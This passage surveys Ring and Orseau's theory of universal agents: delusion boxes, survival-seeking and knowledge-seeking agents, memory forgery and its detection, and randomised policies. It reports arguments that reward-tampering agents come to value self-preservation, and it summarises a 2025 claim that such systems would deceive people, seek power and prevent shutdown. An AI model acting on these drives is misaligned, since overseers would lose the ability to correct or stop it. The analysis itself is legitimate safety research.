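This looks almost the same as the equation for an agent whose code the environment can only read, except that $c_t$ is now part of the observation instead of the agent's action. The agent therefore has to predict $c_t$ and can influence it only through what it does. The last term is the value of the action the returned code would take, so if the environment is likely to return a simpleton's code, the agent estimates its future value from what the simpleton would do.

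Suppose an agent has two steps left and chooses at each between a safe and a risky action. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one gives a reward of 1, but with probability 0.2 the environment then replaces the agent's code with that of a simpleton, which receives no reward. At the last step the agent takes the risky action, since it has no later reward to lose. At the first step the risky action has an expected total reward of $1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$ and the safe one $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, so the agent takes the risky action there too.

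If the same agent has a delusion box that turns every reward into 1, the safe action is worth $1 + 1 = 2$ and the risky one is still worth 1.8, so the agent chooses the safe action. With the box, all actions are equally rewarding as long as the agent's code survives, so they differ only in how much they endanger the code.

### The survival agent and the limits of caution

The survival agent is designed to preserve its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step where the environment returns that code, $c_t = c_0$, and 0 at every other step. It uses the same horizon function as the reward-seeker. Learning about the world helps it foresee dangers, but some experiments may be dangerous, and Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will permanently stop exploring.

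In one example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves its code unchanged, while action 0 makes the environment delete the code for one step and restore it at the next. The environment gives no reward, but it can still penalise the agent, because each deletion lowers the agent's utility by one unit.

A bound like the one for the box gives the belief at which the experiments must end. Let the agent count $m$ steps, and let $P$ be its belief that the environment will keep behaving in this way throughout them. Taking action 1 every time is worth at least $Pm$. Trying action 0 once more is worth at most $P(m-1) + (1-P)m$, which allows for perfect survival if the belief is wrong. The agent is therefore sure to avoid action 0 when

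$$P > \frac{m}{m+1}$$

For $m = 100$ this is about 0.99. To show that the belief eventually becomes strong enough, Ring and Orseau use the technique from Orseau's 2010 proof that AIXI stops exploring. In Aslanides's version of that theorem, there is an environment in which the agent's value stays exactly one half below the best achievable value from some step on.

After the agent tries action 0 for the last time, it receives no further evidence about that action. Suppose the environment then changes so that action 0 no longer deletes anything and becomes the only way to escape a later, permanent deletion. The agent keeps taking action 1 and never discovers the change, so an agent that values only survival can perish because it avoided a small risk.

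### Why the reward-seeker behaves like the survival agent

Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to the best possible survival agent. They assume four things:

- The code that runs is always either the original or a simpleton.
- The simpleton programs the box to output 0, so it receives reward 0.
- The box can change the reward while the true reward still reaches the agent as ordinary information.
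- The agent already knows its environment, including the box.

The argument then has five steps.

1. Both agents have the same horizon function, so they will act alike if they receive the same utility at every step.
2. The reward-seeker's utility is its reward, so $u_t = 1$ exactly when $r_t = 1$.
3. If the original code chose the action at step $t$, that is, if $c_{t-1} = c_0$, then it set the box to output 1, and $r_t = 1$. With any lower reward the agent would have missed a gain that was free, so it would not have been optimal.
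4. If the original code did not choose the action, a simpleton did, and $r_t = 0$.
5. Therefore $r_t = 1$ exactly when $c_{t-1} = c_0$, and the reward-seeker's utility records only whether its code was intact.

The definition of the survival agent uses $c_t$, the code that the environment has just returned, but the argument uses $c_{t-1}$, the code that chose the latest action. The reward at step $t$ does not depend on $c_t$, so a reward-seeker that counts $m$ steps behaves like a survival agent that counts $m-1$. The difference hardly matters when $m$ is large.

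Step 3 limits the result in a more important way, because the two utilities agree only on histories in which the reward-seeker uses the box at every step. They differ on a history in which the original code runs but doesn't use the box. The agents therefore take the same actions in the world, although they value different things. The step also assumes that using the box has no downside. If the inner environment could detect its use and delete the code, the reward-seeker would again have to weigh reward against survival.

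If the environment can also install a tiny program that sets the box to 1 and copies itself, step 4 fails, because this program receives full reward without being the original code. In a world without other threats, the reward-seeker would lose no reward by turning into this program, but the survival agent would lose all its future utility because its original code would be gone.

The argument still holds if the simpleton always receives the same reward $s < 1$. The reward-seeker's utility is then $s$ plus $(1-s)$ times the survival agent's utility, so the same action is best for both. But if the simpleton leaves the box alone and receives whatever reward the world provides, that reward may depend on where the agent was when it lost its code. The reward-seeker might then accept a greater danger in a place where a simpleton would do well.

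**No true information past the box.** Only a learning agent needs this condition. If it had to overwrite everything it sees to fake its reward, it would have to choose between collecting reward and watching for danger. An agent that already knows its environment could predict every threat without observing anything, because the environments in this model are deterministic.

Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a reward-seeker that is still learning behaves similarly and becomes identical to the survival agent in the limit. This is a conjecture, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. Until the reward-seeker discovers the box, it pursues real rewards and may run risks that a survival agent would avoid, so the two will have different experiences. Either may then stop exploring before it has learned enough to act like the other.

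Even the claims about the informed agents are "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the arguments that three of the agents will use the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. The equivalence argument is short enough to check by hand and holds under its conditions, but how often a realistic agent would meet those conditions is still an open question.

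*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains a broader, informal version of the argument. The mere possibility of later tampering with its reward gives an AI system a strong reason to preserve itself, deceive people, and acquire enough power to tamper safely. It must also ensure that nobody switches it off afterwards. This goes beyond the 2011 result, in which the agent has a working box from the beginning. The broader argument depends on how much the agent values the distant future, because a reward-seeker without a box may still gamble with its code, as in the two-step example. The 2025 version assumes a system that counts all rewards until the end of time, for which a safely rigged reward would outweigh almost any immediate gain.

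### Agents that must choose between deceiving themselves and staying safe

Using the box is dangerous for the goal-seeking agent when its code is under threat. The agent may need information from the inner environment to survive, and it cannot get this information while the box is faking its observations. Ring and Orseau expect the agent to do one of two things. It may first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal. Or it may pursue the goal honestly, unless that is more dangerous than using the box.

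The halving weights make this agent reluctant to spend time on safety. Suppose it could reach a perfectly safe place in two steps. The delay divides the value of reaching its goal by four, so the detour is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of surviving long enough to reach the goal without shelter is below one quarter. The agent can reach the goal only once, so it has no reason to survive afterwards.

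The prediction-seeking agent needs the box throughout its life. Ring and Orseau again allow only two programs, the original and a simpleton, but this simpleton passes observations through unchanged. If the world is complex, an agent that becomes the simpleton will make many wrong predictions, so an agent that knows its environment protects its code much as a survival agent does. A learning agent has to look at the world to find out what threatens it, and it risks a prediction error each time it looks.

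It also has less reason to survive than the reward-seeker. If it looks 1,000 steps ahead in an environment of weight $2^{-100}$, it can make at most 100 errors and so lose at most a tenth of the utility at stake, whereas a reward-seeker that becomes a simpleton loses all of it.

### The case for seeking knowledge

The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because a simpleton cannot choose informative experiments. The threat of deletion makes it more timid, but Ring and Orseau argue that it does not become a survival agent. Their example is a closely related agent that has utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent whose code the environment has changed receives only predictable zeros. The related agent must therefore keep its code in order to be surprised, but it would not be surprised in a familiar place either, so it also has to look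 for something new.

The assumption about predictable zeros matters because whether the knowledge-seeker protects its code depends on what it expects to observe after losing it. In the companion paper, it accepted the Simpleton Gambit because the environment would give complex observations to an agent that gave up its code.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four that behaved as its designers intended. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed the design and proved that, unlike AIXI, it is asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. A reward-seeker has to divide its time between exploring and exploiting what it has found, but for a knowledge-seeker these are the same activity, so it has no reason to stop exploring early. It also doesn't need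 a teacher to supply rewards.

This independence is a drawback for anyone who wants an agent to do a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised. The utility function refers only to what the agent's observations rule out, and the horizon function counts only one distant step. The agent's resistance to self-deception therefore does not carry over to an agent built to keep a house warm, for example.

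### Noise, and the repair of 2013

Orseau acknowledged in the 2013 interview that the 2011 knowledge-seeker works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said one could well regard as self-delusion.

The agent seeks observations to which it assigned a low probability. Aslanides explains that an observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in or because the environment is noisy. Observing the result removes the agent's ignorance about its environment, but not the noise. A utility function that depends only on the observation's probability cannot distinguish the two cases.

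The fix is to measure how much the agent's beliefs change. Let $w_q$ be the agent's current belief in environment $q$, scaled so that all the beliefs add up to 1. The entropy of these beliefs, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_q w_q \log_2 w_q$, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in. The new utility is the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it. An agent with this utility is called information-seeking, or KL-KSA, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An agent with utility $-\log_2 \rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the latest observation, is called entropy-seeking.

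Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely. It can pull a lever that shows 0 in one and 1 in the other. Or it can watch a television that, in both environments, shows one of 256 patterns at random. The expected utilities for one step are:

| Utility function | Lever | Television | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\rho$, as in 2011 | −0.5 | −0.004 | television |
| Entropy-seeking, $-\log_2 \rho$ | 1 bit | 8 bits | television |
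| Information-seeking | 1 bit | 0 bits | lever |

Changing the formula is not enough, because the agent must also consider environments that are themselves random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents coincide if all the environments they consider are deterministic. Such an agent represents a random television as a huge collection of programs, each playing its own fixed sequence of patterns. Every new pattern eliminates nearly all of them, and this counts as information. Treating noise as a mixture of deterministic programs doesn't harm prediction, but it hides the difference between learning about the world and learning the latest random outcome.

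*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the information-seeking agent for this larger class. It shows that the agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Orseau expected this agent to behave better than the older one in deterministic worlds too. It would return now and then to the rest of its environment, while the older agent might stay with one source of information for too long.

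Aslanides compared the agents on a grid of 100 tiles, averaging over 50 runs of 200 steps. When he put a source of random observations next to the starting position, the entropy-seeker (utility based on $-\log_2 \rho$) and the agent with utility based on $-\rho$ stayed to watch it, while the information-seeker explored normally. In another test, the only noise came from a tile that dispensed reward three times out of four. With a model that treated every tile separately, the information-seeker visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles, the $-\rho$ agent 86.9%, and the entropy-seeker 72.7%. Aslanides attributes part of the entropy-seeker's poor result to his approximate planning method, which works badly when utility has no upper limit. In a similar test, both the entropy-seeker and the $-\rho$ agent collected more reward than the reward-seeker, and he could not explain why. These results therefore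 illustrate the theory but do not show how large the information-seeker's advantage would be for ideal agents.

The repair also closes a gap in the original argument about the delusion box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the argument assumes the box cannot generate random observations. If it could, the 2011 knowledge-seeker might use the box to supply itself with them. The information-seeker would gain nothing from this, since random output from the box does not change its beliefs about the world.

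However, the information-seeker has no goal left once it has nothing more to learn. When Aslanides used a model in which the only unknown was the position of a single dispenser, the agent found the dispenser and then wandered at random. At that point, it would have no reason to avoid an action that deleted its code.

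## 2012: Whether an agent can tell that its memory has been altered

The 2011 papers exposed the agent's code to the environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, presented at a conference in Oxford in December 2012, Orseau and Ring kept the code safe and exposed the memory instead. They asked whether even an agent with unlimited computation could tell that its memory had been altered.

At each step the agent reads its memory state $m_t$, computes an action and sends it to the environment. The environment returns a complete new memory state instead of a single observation, so $m_{t+1} = o_t$. The first memory state is empty. An environment that doesn't alter the memory's existing contents returns them with a new action-observation pair appended. Any other environment can return any memory state, including one of a different length, and the agent has no second copy to compare it with.

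Orseau and Ring first consider agents that do not suspect their memory has been altered. Such an agent uses its memory as the history in the standard value equation, and takes the action that would be best if that history were real.

### True, counterfeit and consistent memories

Suppose an agent's policy is to output 0 as its first action and then copy the latest observation. After three steps with observations 1, 0 and 0, its actions have been 0, 1 and 0. The history, with each pair written as action then observation, is 01 10 00. Four terms describe what the agent might find in its memory.

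- A memory is **true** if it has one pair for every step so far and only ever grew by adding pairs at the end. Here the earlier states must have been empty, then 01, then 01 10.
- Any other memory is **counterfeit**.
- A memory is **policy-consistent** if its actions are the ones that the agent's policy would have chosen after the recorded observations.
- A memory is **watch-consistent** if it has the right number of pairs, whatever they contain.

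| Memory after three steps | True | Policy-consistent | Watch-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 10 00 | yes | yes | yes |
| 00 01 11 | no | yes | yes |
| 01 00 00 | no | no | yes |
| 01 10 | no | yes | no |

Read literally, the formal definition of a true memory also includes a record that already contained a wrong action when the environment added it. Orseau and Ring evidently mean to exclude such records, because their first proof takes a wrong action to show that the memory was forged.

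### Recomputing the past

The agent can prove that the third memory, 01 00 00, is false. It reads the first recorded observation, 1, and computes that it would have responded with action 1, but the record shows 0. Its code has not changed, and it breaks ties in a fixed order, so it could not have acted differently. The same check works for any deterministic policy. If the environment filled in the actions by tossing a coin, a forged record of 20 steps would pass this check with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A false observation can also reveal the forgery, but only if it would have changed one of the agent's later actions.

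One might hope that an agent with sufficiently complex behaviour could always expose a long forgery. Orseau and Ring prove that it cannot, using an environment that obtains the right actions from the agent itself:

1. The environment lets the memory grow normally for $N$ steps.
2. It removes the last $N/2$ pairs and replaces the last remaining observation with a different one.
3. It starts again from the shortened memory.

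Here are two rounds with $N = 4$ and the copying agent. The environment always adds the observation 0 and changes a 0 to a 1 at each cut.

| Step | Agent's action | Memory the environment then writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 00 |
| 2 | 0 | 00 00 |
| 3 | 0 | 00 00 00 |
| 4 | 0 | 00 00 00 00 |
| 5 | 0 | 00 01 (first cut) |
| 6 | 1 | 00 01 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 00 01 10 00 |
| 8 | 0 | 00 01 10 00 00 |
| 9 | 0 | 00 01 10 00 00 00 |
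| 10 | 0 | 00 01 10 01 (second cut) |

After ten steps the agent remembers four, and its memory passes the check. The environment changes an observation only while it is the last entry in the record, when no recorded action depends on it yet. The agent then responds to the false observation, and its response goes into the record. The method works against every deterministic policy, even if the environment does not know the policy. With $N = 4$ there is one alteration every five steps, so the number of alterations grows in proportion to time.

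The environment also gains information about the agent without the agent being able to notice. By step 6 the environment has received the agent's responses to both 00 00 and 00 01, but the agent remembers only the second. A buyer who could do this to a seller could make lower and lower offers, erasing her memory of each one, until he found the lowest price she would accept.

### What a reliable clock adds

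An agent that could count its own steps would detect this, because after ten steps its memory should contain ten pairs. The environment must not be able to alter the counter, which needs only twenty bits to count a million steps.

The clock also stops the environment from using the agent as a source of correct actions. To find out how the agent responds to an alternative past, the environment would have to build that past from a short record, and the clock would reveal that the record was too short. A forged past of full length therefore has to contain responses to situations that the agent never faced, and the environment has to predict them. This is difficult because the ideal agent is incomputable, so the environment, which is an ordinary program, cannot run the agent's code. It can keep forging pasts only if the agent's behaviour settles into a pattern that a program can compute.

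The prediction-seeking agent settles into such a pattern after the last of its limited number of errors. Suppose that one environment always adds the observation 0 and another always adds 1, and that after $T$ steps in either the agent's behaviour is computable. A third environment acts like the first for $T$ steps. It then replaces the agent's memory at every step, alternating forever between one in which every observation was 1 and one in which every observation was 0. Each memory has the right length. It also contains the actions the agent would have taken in that world, because the environment's program lists the agent's first $T$ actions in each world and computes the rest. Such a program exists, but the argument gives no way to write it, since nobody can compute the list in general.

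Orseau and Ring's argument also applies to the reward-seeking agent, because in some environments the agent stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. A designer could force it to explore enough to learn every environment eventually. But if it must also collect reward in an ever larger share of its steps, it has to explore less and less often, and in some environments its behaviour between explorations will still be computable. If a program can tell which steps fall between explorations, the argument still applies.

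The paper reaches the opposite conclusion for the knowledge-seeking agent. An environment can alter this agent's memory only finitely many times while keeping it both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's next action. Then two environments exist that respond identically to the predicted action but differently to some other action. The agent never takes the other action, so it never learns which environment it is in. This contradicts Orseau's 2011 convergence proof, which shows that the agent eventually performs the experiment that distinguishes them. So no program can always predict the agent's actions, and an environment that cannot predict them cannot invent a consistent past.

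Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument. The environment would not need to predict anything if it could turn the current record into another consistent one by a mechanical change, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. That swap fails because it would alter the agent's first action, which is always the same. Orseau and Ring do not prove that every other mechanical change fails.

Even without the gap, this is a weak guarantee. The number of forgeries is finite but has no set limit, the last one can come at any time, and a single forgery can replace the agent's entire past. The guarantee also requires that the agent never run out of environments to test, because an agent that considered only a short list would become predictable once it had ruled out all but one.

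### Encryption and protected memory

Encrypting its memory so that nobody else could write a convincing one could work for an agent, at best, in environments that let it change what they store, which excludes the environment that always adds a plain 0. Orseau told Muehlhauser in 2013 that obfuscation can only delay someone who wants to hack a memory, even in a natural brain. He added that memory can also be altered without an attack, since a robot might suffer amnesia after a collision, just as people do.

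*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* agrees that the situation seems hopeless for an agent whose whole memory is exposed, but considers a more realistic agent with a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent keeps secret keys there and uses them to compute message authentication codes for the records in the rest of its memory. Each code is a short tag that depends on both the record and the key, so a forger without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered record. The agent then has a reason to protect its secure memory, as the survival agent protects its code.

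A key alone would not stop the environment from restoring an old memory together with its old, valid tag. The agent would also need to keep a protected step counter and include the count in the data it tags. Ordinary authentication codes are also secure only against forgers with limited computing power. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment can compute for any length of time between steps, so it could try every possible key.

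*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that agents should weigh where each memory came from, and warns that hostile text in a memory can redirect an agent long after the agent read it. A label giving a memory's source is useful only if an attacker cannot rewrite the label too. An authentic memory can also mislead. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) uses "false memory" for cases such as a lesson from an environment that has since changed. Its method detects false memories from shifts in a model's internal state, scoring 76% to 97%, where guessing would score 50%.

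### An agent that does not know what time it is

The second half of the 2012 paper is about an agent that knows its memory may be false. This agent has no clock, so it does not know how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring begin by defining the best policy from the position of a designer before the first step. They allow stochastic policies, because they also prove that deterministic ones can be inferior when the environment controls the memory. In an environment $\nu$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

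$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(ao_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \nu(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\, u(o_t) + V^{\pi}_{\nu}(ao_{1:t})\Big]$$

The environment's response depends on everything that has actually happened, while the agent's action depends only on $o_{t-1}$, the memory the environment last wrote. Utility also depends only on this memory, so a false record of success gives as much utility as a true one. The best policy has the highest value at the start, averaged over all environments by their prior weights.

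This definition does little to help an agent that has memory $m$ and wants to know which environment it is in. AIXI knows its past and only has to plan forward, but an agent without a reliable past has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it will read a new memory. At that step it will not know what came before, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led to the new one, and how it would have acted on each. But those earlier actions depended on predictions about the future, so the agent has to know how it plans in order to reconstruct the past that it needs for planning.

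### The probability of a memory state

Orseau and Ring start with the simpler case of an observer that takes no actions. Each environment $q$ is then a program that outputs a sequence of memory states, and the probability of finding oneself in state $m$ is

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the memory state that $q$ outputs at step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the weights $\gamma_t$. The inner sum adds the weights of the steps at which $q$ outputs $m$. Suppose the first 100 steps count equally and later ones don't count. A program that outputs $m$ at every step then gives $m$ probability 1, while a program that lists all possible memories without repetition gives $m$ probability 0.01 if it appears within those 100 steps. The observer can use the formula without knowing the time. But the weights must have a finite sum,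 so they cannot all be equal, and they favour early steps. According to Orseau and Ring, the closest possible choice to equal weights is $2^{-K(t)}$.

For an agent that acts, they avoid the regress by counting every possible sequence of actions equally, whatever policy might have produced it. Let $|A|$ be the number of possible actions and $n_q(t,m)$ the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ outputs $m$. Then

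$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_t \gamma_t\, \frac{n_q(t,m)}{|A|^t}$$

An environment's share of this total is the agent's belief that it is in that environment. Orseau and Ring try the formula on three environments:

- The **copycat** environment writes the agent's own actions so far into its memory.
- The **static** environment writes the same fixed string at every step.
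- The **print-ones** environment writes a string of $t$ ones at step $t$, whatever the agent does.

Suppose there are two actions, 100 steps count equally, and the agent finds 20 bits in its memory. Suppose also that the three programs are equally long, except that the static one must store its string. Twenty random bits take 20 bits to store. Twenty ones take about 5, enough to write the number 20 in binary. Leaving out the part of the prior weight that all three share, the contributions are:

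| Environment | Memory of 20 random bits | Memory of 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $2^{-20}/100 \approx 0.00000001$ | $2^{-20}/100 \approx 0.00000001$ |
| Static | $2^{-20} \approx 0.000001$ | $2^{-5} \approx 0.03$ |
| Print-ones | 0 | $1/100 = 0.01$ |

The copycat environment produces a given string of 20 bits only at step 20, and only after one of about a million possible action sequences. Storing a random string lowers the static environment's prior weight by the same factor of a million, but the static environment then outputs the string at every step. An agent with the random string in its memory is therefore 99% sure that it is in the static environment. An agent with 20 ones in its memory assigns about 76% to the static environment, 24% to print-ones and almost nothing to copycat. If the step weights were $2^{-K(t)}$ instead, step 20 would have a weight of about $2^{-5}$, and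 static and print-ones would be about equally likely.

Although the static environment is highly probable, it should not affect the agent's decision, because every action has the same result there. With the random string, the agent should act as if it were in the copycat environment, since that is the only one of the three remaining possible environments where its action makes a difference.

Counting all action sequences equally ignores what the agent could know about itself. If its policy is to take action 1 whatever it remembers, its memory at step 20 in the copycat environment is certain to be 20 ones. The contribution should then be 0.01, about a million times the figure in the table.

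Orseau and Ring suspected there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities. The choice of step weights changes the agent's beliefs, and nothing in the problem determines it. Counting only the first time an environment outputs $m$ would remove the need for weights. But then a program that outputs $m$ once would count as much as one that outputs it forever, and they were not sure that this reflects how probable the memory is. The reference machine also matters, especially for a memory this short. On a machine where the copycat program was ten bits shorter, the agent with the random string would think copycat ten times as likely as static.

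### Later answers to the same problem

Game theorists call an agent's inability to remember what it once knew "imperfect recall". In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) handle the regress by looking for an equilibrium. They take a strategy as given, compute from it what the agent should believe at each moment, and check whether those beliefs would give the agent a reason to depart from it. Unlike Orseau and Ring's formula, this method makes the agent's beliefs depend on how it acts.

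They find two reasonable rules for forming the beliefs. Suppose an agent comes to a junction and turns left or right with equal probability. If it turns right, it never sees the junction again. If it turns left, it returns once and cannot tell the second visit from the first. When the agent finds itself at the junction, the two rules give different probabilities that this is a journey on which it turns right the first time. "Generalised thirding" counts every visit and gives 1/3. "Generalised double halving" counts each journey once if it includes the junction, and gives 1/2. Orseau and Ring's formula adds up every occurrence of a memory state, so it is a discounted form of thirding. The alternative the pair were unsure about, counting only first occurrences, corresponds to halving.

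Either rule can lead to good decisions if the agent makes a suitable assumption about what its choice affects. A thirding agent should assume that changing its action now leaves its actions at identical-looking moments unchanged, while a halving agent should assume that they all change together. Under both rules, the strategy that is best from the outset is an equilibrium, but some worse strategies are also equilibria. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the best strategy yields 1.25, but a halving agent can end up in an equilibrium that yields 1, and a thirding agent in one that yields 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that games with several players may have no equilibrium in the usual sense, and that determining whether one exists is computationally hard. The players in these games know every possible course of events and its probability, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent would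 need a prior over environments.

Other writers have concentrated on the prior. *Summary of UDASSA* describes conscious beings as patterns of information, and gives each string of bits the probability that a universal computer will output it from a random program. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, tries to derive physics from the probability of an observer's next state given only the present one. He wanted to allow transitions to states with less information, since memories can disappear, but algorithmic probability gives the chance of the next bit after the bits so far, so his observers never forget anything. He acknowledges that the theory does not treat memory erasure consistently, and suspects that a better one would need states with more structure than strings of bits. In the "bit model" that *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes, every state still contains all the earlier ones,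 so in Orseau and Ring's terms all memories are true. Memories are also all true in the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which models its own actions in the same way as its observations but reads both from an intact history.

Müller also argues that no reference machine is the correct one, and accepts only predictions that hold for all of them. This works for long sequences, because the choice of machine matters less as a sequence grows, but it would give the agent with 20 bits in its memory almost no predictions.

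### Agents that act at random

Orseau and Ring left open what happens to the consistency check if the environment can also change the agent's code, or if the agent's policy is stochastic. If its code can change, the agent can no longer infer what it would have done, because it may have been running a different program. If its policy is stochastic, the agent can still calculate how probable its recorded actions are. For example, if it takes action 1 nine times out of ten and action 0 otherwise, a record of 20 zeros has a probability of $10^{-20}$ and is almost certainly false, but a record with two zeros among 20 actions is unremarkable.

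Language models are agents of this second kind, since they draw each word from a probability distribution and others can edit the text that serves as their memory. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and one another's answers. Each model was more certain of the next word when the text was its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of this difference to an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest word was under the model's earlier predictions, which is roughly the probabilistic version of Orseau and Ring's check. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models sometimes notice when someone has altered their earlier output, and rarely raise a false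 alarm.

The check weakens as the agent's behaviour becomes more random. An agent that chooses every action by tossing a fair coin is equally likely to produce any record of 20 actions, so it cannot use its recorded actions to judge whether its memory is false.

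## 2012: Why random action can beat unlimited deterministic computation

A deterministic agent can detect some forged records because it knows what it would have done. But *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* also shows that in one simple environment, this predictability leaves every deterministic agent with no reward, however much it computes, while an agent that acts at random does well.

### The theorem and its proof

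The agent seeks reward and again remembers only what the environment last wrote. Its memory no longer has to look like a record of past actions and observations. The environment writes only "no reward" or "reward", worth 0 and 1 respectively.

1. At step 1 the agent's memory is empty. Whatever the agent does, the environment writes "no reward".
2. At step 2 the agent acts on that memory. The environment stores the action, $a_2$, and writes "no reward" again.
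3. At every later step the environment compares the agent's action with $a_2$. It writes "no reward" if they are the same and "reward" if they differ.

Theorem 3 of the paper states that any deterministic reward-seeking policy $\pi$ does arbitrarily worse here than the uniform policy $\tilde\pi$, which gives every action the same probability at every step. If $r^{\pi}_t$ and $r^{\tilde\pi}_t$ are the rewards of the two policies at step $t$, there is a number $c$ between 0 and 1 such that

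$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(r^{\tilde\pi}_t - r^{\pi}_t\big) > c$$

The deterministic agent reads "no reward" at step 2 and takes some action $a_2$. At step 3 it reads "no reward" again. The same program with the same input gives the same output, so the agent repeats $a_2$ and the environment writes "no reward" again. Every later step goes the same way. The environment stores the action from step 2 rather than step 1 because the memory is empty at step 1, and an agent might respond differently to an empty memory. A comparison with its first action would therefore not catch every deterministic agent.

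The uniform agent repeats $a_2$ with probability $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. From step 3 on, it therefore earns a reward with probability $1 - 1/|A|$ at each step, which is also its long-run average reward. The paper gives this average as $1/|A|$, which is the probability of getting no reward. The two values are equal only when there are two actions. The correct value makes the theorem stronger. With 100 actions, the uniform agent averages 0.99, but the paper's formula would give 0.01, which would make "arbitrarily worse" hard to justify.

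Here are the first six steps with two actions, 0 and 1. The deterministic agent plays 1 when its memory is empty and 0 when it reads "no reward". The other agent chooses each action by tossing a coin and gets 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Step | Deterministic: memory | Action | Reward | Coin-tosser: memory | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1 | 0 | empty | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | no reward | 0 | 0 | no reward | 0 | 0 |
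| 3 | no reward | 0 | 0 | no reward | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no reward | 0 | 0 | reward | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no reward | 0 | 0 | no reward | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | no reward | 0 | 0 | no reward | 1 | 1 |

Knowing exactly how the environment works would not help the deterministic agent. It could work out that from step 3 on it should act differently than it did at step 2, but it cannot tell step 3 from step 2. Any reasoning that leads it to a new action at step 3 would already have led it to that action at step 2.

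The standard model's argument against random choice assumes that each option has a fixed value. Here the value of an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it at step 2, and therefore on the agent's policy. For an agent that always plays the same action, 0 or 1, the winning action would be the other one.

### A better policy than tossing a coin

The uniform policy ignores the agent's memory. An agent with two actions can do better by using its memory, although Orseau and Ring do not calculate this case. Suppose the agent plays 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise after "no reward", and always plays 1 after "reward".

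With probability $p$, the agent's action at step 2 is 0. It then earns nothing until it draws a 1, which takes $1/(1-p)$ steps on average. From then on, its memory contains "reward", so it plays 1 and earns a reward at every step, which makes its long-run average reward 1.

With probability $1-p$, the agent's action at step 2 is 1. In that case, it earns a reward by playing 0, but this changes its memory to "reward", so it plays 1 at the next step and earns nothing. Let $x$ be the share of steps that bring a reward. The agent can earn a reward only if it earned none at the previous step, and then it does so with probability $p$, so $x = p(1-x)$ and $x = p/(1+p)$.

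Averaging over the two cases gives

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\,\frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

| $p$ | Long-run average | Average wait for the first reward if the action at step 2 was 0 | Average over steps 3 to 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 steps | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 steps | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 100 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.9995 | 1,000 steps | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | forever | 0 |

The long-run average reward approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 1, but is 0 at $p = 1$ exactly. When $p$ is close to 1, the agent will almost certainly play 0 at step 2, and it then needs to play something other than 0 only once to earn a reward at every step from then on. The closer $p$ is to 1, the longer this takes on average, but a finite delay doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. At $p = 1$, the agent never plays anything other than 0, so the delay is infinite.

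The last column has no such jump, because the expected reward over any fixed number of steps changes smoothly with $p$. For the 100 steps in the table, the best $p$ is about 0.87. A universal agent also has a best $p$ below 1, because its horizon function has a finite sum. If only the long-run average matters, there is no best policy of this kind, because a $p$ closer to 1 always does better.

### What the environment must not be able to reset

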